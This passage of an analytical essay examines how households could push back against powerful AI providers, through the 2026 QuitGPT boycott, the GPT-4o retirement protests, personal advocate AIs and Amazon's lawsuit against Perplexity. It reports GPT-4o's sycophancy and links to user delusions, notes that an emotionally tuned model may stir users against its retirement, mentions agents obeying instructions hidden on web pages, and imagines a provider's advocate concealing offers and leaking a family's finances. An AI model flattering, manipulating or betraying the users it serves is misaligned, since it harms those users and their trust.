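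In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, yet citizens receive secure public jobs, subsidies and free medical care. If people received only what their labour was worth to the state, the foreigners would do better than they do. Citizens do well because they belong to the political community and their rulers want their loyalty, whereas the state can send foreign workers home. A household could benefit in the same way if its AI provider were a state with human rulers. A company or a group of AI systems would need some other reason to treat the household as part of its community.

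### What the weaker side still had

These weaker groups all have or had something that stronger parties wanted or feared. The merchants brought trade, the Great Lakes nations had warriors and furs, and the Mongols' Chinese subjects paid taxes. Citizens of the Gulf states can serve their rulers or rebel against them. Historical analogies are therefore most useful for the years when AI providers still need people. They can't show how a stronger party would behave if it wanted nothing from the weaker one and didn't fear it, or whether an AI system would respond to threats or feel pity as human rulers sometimes did.

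The Aboriginal exiles from Tasmania came closest to the household's position. They had given up their land and could no longer fight, and the colony had no need of their labour. The government had promised to look after them and supplied their food, housing and medical care on Flinders Island. About 200 people went there. Most died, chiefly of disease, and only 47 were left when the government moved them back to the Tasmanian mainland in 1847.

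Their petition to Queen Victoria against the settlement's commandant had some effect, as the government removed him after an inquiry. The exiles could not force his removal and relied on distant officials who were willing to listen.

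## What the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT shows about exit

OpenAI, unlike the household's provider, still needs its users. Those who turned against the company in early 2026 could close their accounts in minutes, and several rivals wanted their business. The boycott of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, therefore tests exit under favourable conditions.

### From political donations to a Pentagon contract

The boycott began over political donations. Public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. MAGA Inc. supports President Donald Trump and is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums. A loose group of activists responded with QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. About 17,000 people signed its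 early pledges, and the organisers claimed 700,000 by mid-February, according to the public relations site Everything-PR.

The campaign grew much larger after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Anthropic refused because it didn't want them used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February it lost its Pentagon contract. Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months, and Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term the government usually reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon,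 worth up to $200 million.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just supported Anthropic's position, so many users thought the deal was opportunistic. They spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides for moving to Claude. By Saturday Claude had more US downloads than any other app, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

The Pentagon, a very large customer, had also used exit. It left Anthropic and imposed a sanction, but Anthropic kept its conditions. A company that cares enough about something can accept losing even a customer that large, and in this case people who approved of the refusal brought Anthropic new business.

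### How many people left

Most figures journalists quoted came from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app usage. Its first measurements appeared in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported the organisers' own count of 2.5 million participants in early March. In a later interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers claimed 4.5 million participants and more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions (*Raving Against the Machine*).

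| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT up 295% on 28 February | People removing the app, compared with the day before | How many people that was, and whether they also cancelled a subscription |
| US downloads of Claude up 37%, then 51% | New installations on 27 and 28 February, each compared with the day before | Whether the new users gave up ChatGPT |
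| US daily users of ChatGPT down 13% on 28 February | People using it that Saturday, compared with Friday | How much of the fall happens every weekend |
| 2.5 million participants | People who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the campaign | How many stopped using ChatGPT |
| 200,000 cancellations | The organisers' estimate of subscriptions they ended | Whether it is accurate, since Psst.org did not check it |

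Claude's two increases together doubled its daily US downloads. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so enough people to transform Claude's business could switch with little effect on ChatGPT. Lee found that by Sunday, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level, although visits to its website had fallen by 17%.

TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* points out that the campaign estimated the 2.5 million from signatures, social media shares and app data. Even if 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have made up less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

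Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimates what a much bigger boycott would cost OpenAI. If ten million people left, and 5% of them had been paying about $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. The annual loss would be about 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Alberto also applies a threshold from an experiment in which small groups abandoned a convention once a quarter of their members pushed for a new one. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people, though Alberto accepts that customers may abandon a product more easily than a group abandons a convention.

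That threshold is much too high if the aim is to change one decision. A boycott then only has to cost the company more than the decision is worth. At $20 a month, about 830,000 subscribers would have to stay away for a year to cost OpenAI $200 million, the most its Pentagon contract could bring in. That is less than 2% of the roughly 50 million people who were paying. The organisers claim about a quarter of the 830,000. (This compares revenue only, and ignores any later contracts that the first one might lead to.)

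### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording for the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the original text, which ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. Without the addition, the Pentagon could have used location and browsing data from commercial brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

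These improvements are real but limited. The ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not apply when an agency picks up information about Americans while looking for something else. When Axios reported the change, the two sides had not yet formally signed it. OpenAI also kept the contract. It responded to criticism of the donations that had started the boycott by saying that employees' political activity was personal and that the company itself had not given to super PACs. In September QuitGPT's organisers were still fighting Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman helped to create, according to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* site.

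Lost customers were probably not the main reason for the new wording. Altman approached the Pentagon within days of the announcement, before anyone could know whether the people who had left would stay away. Axios attributes the change to a "widespread backlash", during which Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. He wrote to employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Some staff were already organising, and Townhall (2026) mentions almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees who signed their names during the dispute. The boycott's organisers credit both public and employee pressure.

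Nobody outside OpenAI can properly separate these influences, because many people used exit and voice together. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the same Saturday that uninstalls jumped. OpenAI could learn from the reviews why people were leaving, and it had a reason to read them because so many users were uninstalling the app.

The new wording may also have been easy to concede. A Pentagon official told Axios it showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon had no plans for mass surveillance, it and OpenAI gave up very little by changing the wording. Clark and colleagues' game would predict that modest pressure could change a few sentences, but that ending a $200 million contract would have taken much more.

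### Did they stay away?

People kept leaving after OpenAI changed the contract. US uninstalls peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9–15 March, according to *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026). Claude led ChatGPT in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT's lead afterwards was much narrower than before.

Claude's share of the US chatbot app market rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). But Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share had already fallen by 24 points in the year to January, or about two points a month. It fell by 2.4 points a month from January to April, so the boycott can explain only a small part of the decline. Claude's rise was much more abrupt, though Anthropic had also run Super Bowl advertisements that raised its daily users by 11%,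 according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

A person who installs Claude may also keep ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that one in five AI users already had more than one AI app before the Pentagon deal. According to Apptopia's figures, half of casual users stop using AI apps in any given month, and about a quarter of all lapsed users return each month. So some of the people who uninstalled ChatGPT in March would have left anyway, and some have probably come back.

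OpenAI's revenue suffered in early 2026, but the boycott doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The company missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* reports that subscribers were also leaving, but that ChatGPT's growth had already slowed in late 2025.

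In February ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million individual subscribers. By December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The user totals may count a person with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), but that probably affects both totals. The boycott may have slowed ChatGPT's growth, but it didn't stop it.

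Customers who wanted lower prices seem to have had more success. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that by July many businesses were turning to cheaper models, including Chinese ones, and that OpenAI cut the price of its low-cost model Luna by 80%. Businesses that spend heavily on AI have a strong reason to compare prices every month, whereas anger about a contract fades. A provider also knows it can win back customers who left over price by charging less.

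### What it costs to switch

Switching chatbots takes minutes if you only ask occasional questions. It takes longer if the chatbot has stored facts about your health, your job and how you like things explained, because a new one starts without them. You may also have saved instructions, built small custom assistants, or connected the service to your email and files, and you would have to set these up again.

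Companies have made some of this easier. ChatGPT lets users export past conversations, and around the time of the boycott Anthropic released a feature for importing memories into Claude. Lee suggests this feature may help explain why new users were willing to pay for Claude. Anthropic had an obvious reason to build it, since a company trying to win customers wants them to be able to bring their data.

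Portability laws are useful when the old company doesn't want to help users leave. European data protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company, which they can pass to a rival. But this right doesn't generally cover what the company has inferred about them, which may be a large part of what makes an assistant useful. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also required cloud services to help business customers move elsewhere.

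Leaving is much harder for organisations than for individuals. A business may have built an AI model into its software, tested its products with that model and trained its staff to use it. Even during a furious dispute, Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. But a provider loses more money when an organisation leaves than when an individual does. The boycott's organisers say a campaigner at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. About 4,200 people with $20-a-month subscriptions pay that much in a year.

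Leaving AI altogether is harder still. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that even people who delete every chatbot encounter AI in banking, search engines, email and maps. Exit is therefore more practical for people who object to one company than for those who object to all of them.

Moving to the rival with the $900 allowance was worthwhile for the household when switching cost them the equivalent of $50 a month. If the rival's doctors can't get the daughter's records and starting again costs the equivalent of $400 a month, leaving would make the family $100 a month worse off than staying, so even a provider that values their custom can ignore their complaint. A portability law could make their threat to leave believable again, but it wouldn't give the provider more reason to keep them.

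### What would be different for the household

ChatGPT's users could switch to Anthropic, which had just refused the terms that the boycotters objected to. This made their exit different from the case Hirschman worried about, where rival firms simply swap dissatisfied customers. Anthropic also wanted these users, because each new subscriber brought in money. The household would need a rival willing to pay for the daughter's treatment and get nothing in return. An open-weight model might give the parents good medical advice, but they would still need someone to pay for the treatment.

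The boycotters' grievance was also unusual, because most of them hadn't been harmed themselves and objected to what the Pentagon might do with OpenAI's technology. This probably limited how long they stayed angry, but it also made the complaint easier for OpenAI to answer. New wording could reassure some of them without the company giving up much. By contrast, the household's complaint is about the $400 itself, so the provider can't settle it without giving up what it gained from the cut.

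However, QuitGPT shows that people will sometimes leave a company because of how it might treat others. If the household's provider also sold something to people who still had money, those customers could leave on the family's behalf. If each of them brought the provider $20 a month in profit, twenty departures would offset the $400 a month it saves by cutting one family's allowance. Cutting the allowances of ten million families would save it $4 billion a month, and 200 million customers would have to leave to offset that, which is 80 times the number QuitGPT claimed in early March.

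## What the protests over GPT-4o show about voice

The users who protested over GPT-4o wanted back a model that many of them had talked to every day. Most people who boycotted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract, by contrast, hadn't lost anything themselves. OpenAI gave in to the GPT-4o protesters in 2025 but refused them in 2026.

### Two removals, six months apart

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all" and that the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history.

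The next day Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that the model would return for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. He said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying user had it again, but people with free accounts didn't get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

In October Altman promised that paying adults would keep access to GPT-4o, at least for now, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users planned demonstrations outside the company's headquarters. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises, including its promise about notice. OpenAI retired the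 model on 13 February as planned.

The protest against GPT-4o's final retirement failed, although it was probably louder than the earlier protest that succeeded. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement.

The first protest still won users six more months with the model. But Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got 15 days. Software developers often get much longer. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice when it retired its Claude 3 models, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026), and OpenAI gave developers a year's notice before closing one of its services. Altman's promise didn't specify a number of days or a penalty, so users had nothing to enforce.

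### What the protesters wrote

Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examines the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag. The posts came from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten labels applied, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion or relying on it to get work done.

About 13% of posts showed practical dependence and about 27% showed personal attachment. These shares are rough, because one attachment label in the paper's appendix, for treating the model as more than a tool, alone covers 33% of posts. Some users had named their companions and thought no other model could replace them, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

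Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made claims about rights or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The difference came from only 31 posts, which said OpenAI had "forced" or "imposed" the change. Of these, 52% made such claims. Among 41 posts that complained about lost choice in milder terms, the share was no higher than usual.

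Lai acknowledges that this is only an association. Every post carried the movement's hashtag, so the data can't show what turned a privately unhappy user into a protester. Finding that out would require following the same people over time, including those who were upset but kept quiet.

Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in the sample, and people who use a protest hashtag don't represent GPT-4o's users in general. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones but only 38% of the English ones. Its sample is small and it defines attachment differently, but the result suggests that an English-only study could miss some of the most attached users.

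The posts Wu studied are in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini sorted them by content, and the checks on its accuracy are unfinished. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's reasons for retiring the model

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its retirement notice that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendlier style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

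The notice did not change access through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. But according to Wu, four days after the retirement OpenAI withdrew the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving developers with an older one.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. Free users couldn't choose the model, and subscribers had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. From September, ChatGPT could also override the user's choice of model when a conversation became emotional. OpenAI had therefore helped cause the low usage it gave as a reason for retiring the model. Even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people, as To Vima points out.

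### Why the first protest worked and the second failed

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 15 days |
| Who lost GPT-4o | Most ChatGPT users, overnight | Subscribers who still chose it |
| What protesters wanted | The return of a model OpenAI had just withdrawn | Access with no end date |
| Replacement | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, adjusted after the earlier complaints |
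| Reported harm | Press reports of users with delusions | More such reports, and 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users |
| Result | Restored for paying users within days | Retired on schedule |

The fall in the number of affected users is well documented. Even if 500,000 subscribers still used GPT-4o in January and all of them had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost no more than about 0.4% of the revenue it hoped for, as in Alberto's imagined boycott. In August, the company didn't yet know how many people would keep using the old model if given the choice.

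There is less evidence that threats to cancel decided the first outcome, the restoration of GPT-4o. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) connected the two in its headline, and Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* quoted a Reddit user who was cancelling. But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that week that ChatGPT's usage was still growing (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*). OpenAI had a reason to play down any losses, and usage can grow while some subscribers leave. Still, OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, who could reduce its revenue by cancelling.

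Turley gave a different explanation for the reversal. He said OpenAI had wanted to spare people from choosing between models, and hadn't realised how many subscribers on its cheaper plans cared which one they used. He also said total usage figures can hide how the heaviest users feel. If he is right, the complaints worked because OpenAI learned something from them, which is the role *Taking Voice Seriously* gives to voice without a threat.

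By February, the complaints contained little that OpenAI didn't already know. It had expected some users to be upset, and staff had discussed in advance how to announce the decision respectfully.

Bringing back GPT-4o in August probably cost OpenAI little. It had kept the older models for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, so it only had to offer GPT-4o to more people. Turley said cost "definitely" wasn't the reason for removing it, though he accepted that old models cost something to run. In February the protesters wanted OpenAI to keep running it indefinitely for a small group. But the company was still serving a version of GPT-4o to developers, so computing costs can't be the whole explanation. Without figures for those costs, it is unclear how much they mattered.

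Safety is a better-supported explanation, although OpenAI didn't mention it in the retirement notice. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision by the company. OpenAI already had concerns about the model in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o absurdly flattering, but it still brought the model back that August despite press reports of delusions. The lawsuits made it riskier to keep the model.

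The record therefore best supports the explanation that OpenAI retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and concern about harm was growing. Lawyers for the users and families suing OpenAI say their cases pushed it to act. If the lawyers are right, these users and families got what they wanted in February. They could ask a court to make OpenAI pay, while the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o could mostly just cancel their subscriptions.

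### How attachment helps and weakens a protest

Attachment to GPT-4o gave its users a reason to speak out, and it kept some of them posting long after their protests had failed. Hirschman valued loyalty for a similar effect, but these users were loyal to a model and often furious with the company that ran it.

The same attachment can weaken a threat to leave. Suppose a subscriber values ChatGPT with GPT-4o at $50 a month, and values either ChatGPT without it or a rival chatbot at $25. Both services cost $20 a month. While GPT-4o is available, staying is worth $30 after the subscription price and switching is worth $5, so OpenAI could raise its price to almost $45 before the subscriber would leave. Attachment makes this customer less likely to leave over higher prices, worse terms or anything else short of removing the model.

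If OpenAI does remove GPT-4o, the subscriber loses $25 a month in value. Switching to a rival is now easy, but it recovers none of that loss because the rival doesn't have GPT-4o either. Subscribers who hope OpenAI will reverse its decision again also have a reason to keep their accounts. A company that understands this can expect a lot of anger but relatively few cancellations.

The posts fit this picture. Lai found few stories of people moving elsewhere, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. But people who had moved to a rival would have had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

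Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to rebuild their companions through the API. This let them leave ChatGPT, but they still depended on OpenAI, which could withdraw the model from the API too. An open-weight release would have let them leave the company completely. About 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for that or for some other way to preserve the model. Only OpenAI held the model these users wanted, so the chokepoint worked against them.

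Users' attachment also gave critics a reason to discount the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. On this view, a more passionate protest strengthens the case for removing the model. Many users resented being discounted in this way, and about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of users as addicted, deluded or fake.

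### The case for retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI may have been right to refuse. It had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, and the resulting model was very good at telling people what they wanted to hear. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-linked delusions. The group says most of them involve GPT-4o, and its founder thought the retirement was overdue.

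Other people credit the model with keeping them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Neither kind of account shows how many people GPT-4o helped or harmed. A company that never retired a model its users loved would have to keep some dangerous ones.

A provider that cared a great deal about its users might therefore still have refused them, so the second protest is weak evidence that OpenAI ignores users whose departure would do it little harm. Safety could also justify a short notice period, though it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI leaving a version of GPT-4o open to any developer.

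The household's complaint looks simpler, since nobody has suggested that the daughter's treatment harms her. But a provider that wanted to save $400 a month could claim that some of it was unnecessary or even dangerous. The provider holds her medical records, and the parents would need a doctor or AI system independent of the provider to disprove the claim.

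## Personal advocate AIs and the right to use them with a provider

An AI system that worked for the parents could do much of this checking. It could compare the daughter's treatment with medical guidelines, find an independent specialist, and respond to the provider's claim the same day. Rich families already hire lawyers and accountants for disputes like this, but few people can afford to hire one for a dispute over $400 a month. An advocate AI might do similar work for almost nothing. Unlike an assistant supplied by the provider, it would answer only to the family.

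### What an advocate could do after the cut

| Task | What the advocate does for the household | Exit or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the terms | Finds the clause that promises $1,000 and the deadline for objecting | Neither, but both need it |
| Detect the cut | Compares every payment with the promise | Neither, but both need it |
| Compare offers | Finds the rival's $900 allowance and checks that it covers the treatment | Prepares for exit, and makes a complaint more credible |
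| File an appeal | Sends the contract, the payment records and a doctor's letter | Voice |
| Coordinate | Shares evidence with other households' advocates and plans a joint response | Voice, or exit if the households leave together |
| Carry out a switch | Moves records, appointments and payments to the rival | Exit |

In Clark and colleagues' game, complaining and moving each cost the family the equivalent of $50 a month. If an advocate reduced each cost to $5, a successful complaint would leave the family $395 a month better off than accepting the cut, up from $350. Moving would be worth $295 a month, up from $250.

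The advocate would matter more if moving were difficult. If starting again with the rival's doctors costs the equivalent of $400 a month, the family can't credibly threaten to leave. An advocate that reduced this cost below $300 would make the threat credible, and a company that valued the family's business at $700 would restore the allowance.

Advocates could also make it easier for households to unite. In the example based on Park and Tegmark's model, an impatient neighbour refused to join because joining cost $500 and was worth only about $360. The neighbour would join if advocates did most of the organising and the cost fell to $100. Advocates that shared their families' medical information with each other might also discover that the review of kidney treatment was about to extend to asthma treatment, which is the evidence the first family needed in Che and colleagues' model. But some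 families would refuse to share this information.

Making complaints easy to file has a drawback, though. When someone spends a whole afternoon on a complaint, the company can tell that the problem matters to them. If ten million advocates appealed against every small change, the company would learn little from the number of appeals and might have its own AI reject them all. The advocates' usefulness would also depend heavily on how well they bargain, which researchers have begun to test.

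### Agents that serve users and agents that serve platforms

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that unless somebody intervenes, people will probably get "platform agents" rather than personal advocates. They expect the first successful agents to serve the companies that already run search, shopping and social media, or companies trying to replace them. These companies have the users, and their records of what those users do online are good training data for agents. They have also spent billions on AI and want a return.

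A platform agent would know its user far better than a shopping site does, because it would also handle their email, money and appointments. The company that runs it could use this knowledge to influence them individually. It could favour its own products or those of advertisers, and users would be less likely to notice once they had stopped comparing products themselves. Leaving would get harder each year, because a new agent wouldn't know what the old one had learned.

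Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" instead, which would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They make three demands:

- Public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. An advocate built on a company's closed model depends on that company's goodwill. Even an open-weight model may come with a licence that forbids using it to draw revenue away from its developer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democratic governments to fund public models, and affordable computing power for people whose devices can't run them.
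- Open standards, so that agents from different developers can communicate and prove what they are. Each agent would carry a credential describing its abilities and identifying, probably through an anonymous code, a person or company that others can hold responsible. Clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion, much as payment networks do.
- Market rules against foreclosure, which means shutting competitors out. Regulators could forbid platforms to block agents from their websites, and could perhaps make them offer approved agents a direct connection. Kapoor and colleagues think this would give users "a real threat of exit".

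The second demand could backfire without the third, because identifying an agent makes it easier to block as well as easier to hold responsible. The EU has dealt with a similar problem in banking. Since 2018, its banks have had to let licensed companies read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. Those companies must identify themselves, and a bank can refuse them only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud.

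Kapoor and colleagues accept that many people may prefer a platform's agent for its convenience, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They think agents have a better chance because one agent could work across many services. For example, it could create a group chat for people who use different messaging apps, without needing the companies behind those apps to cooperate. But this works only if those companies can't block the agent.

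### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep its store closed to an AI agent that can shop for its user. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. The two companies had already clashed in November 2024, when Amazon objected to an earlier product that let Perplexity's subscribers buy from Amazon through accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the companies had settled terms, then broke the agreement.

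In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity refused, and Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

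Federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity over its Comet browser on 9 March 2026. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

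On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. Its decision depends on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains step by step:

1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
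4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court read this to mean a person. It held that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, and that the user is the person who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed them.

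The court's second reason for reading the law narrowly was that the same words define a crime. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping. Judge Milan Smith wrote that blocking Perplexity would leave consumers with less choice and hold back a new technology without good reason. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might give customers a worse shopping experience, but according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court answered that customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

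### What Amazon can still do

The ruling does not give anyone a right to use an agent on Amazon. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws, and left open other claims, including tort claims. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

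Contract claims can be just as effective. Ropes & Gray (2026) cite hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms too. The court protected Perplexity by holding that the user accesses Amazon, but this made the user the obvious person to blame. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon would probably rather not sue its customers, but it could easily close their accounts. A shopper who lost an Amazon account could shop elsewhere, but the family could lose its income and home if the household's provider closed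 its account for using an outside agent.

Cooley warns that a court might also reach a different result if an agent had more autonomy or if its developer's servers contacted the website directly. The most useful advocate for the household would check the allowance every night and appeal without waiting for instructions. It might run in a private cloud because the family's computer is too old. The August ruling gives an advocate like this less protection than a shopping assistant that follows instructions in an open browser window.

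Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems and are best placed to guard against the damage (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The dispute therefore continues in the lower court, and the August decision may not stand if the facts behind it turn out to be wrong.

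Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's terms. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. A company that can detect and block an agent doesn't need to win in court to keep it out, so the agent's developer or users would need a law that requires the company to let it in.

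Amazon has some good reasons for caution. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can't see passwords. An agent with access to a family's account could leak medical records or follow instructions that a fraudster hid on a web page. A provider should be able to refuse an agent that fails a security test, but if it also writes the test, it can design one that every effective advocate will fail.

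According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, though shoppers might consider this an advantage. A company that sells products and also controls who may help customers choose them has a conflict of interest, regardless of its security concerns.

### Who else the advocate might serve

The household's provider might offer the family a free advocate. This would be convenient, because the advocate would already have the daughter's records and couldn't be locked out. But it might never mention the rival's $900 allowance, and the family wouldn't know what it had missed. The advocate could also tell the provider how much money the family has saved and how afraid the parents are of interrupting the treatment. The provider could then work out the smallest offer that would keep the family. In the example, that is just over $850, because the rival's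 $900 is worth $850 after the cost of moving.

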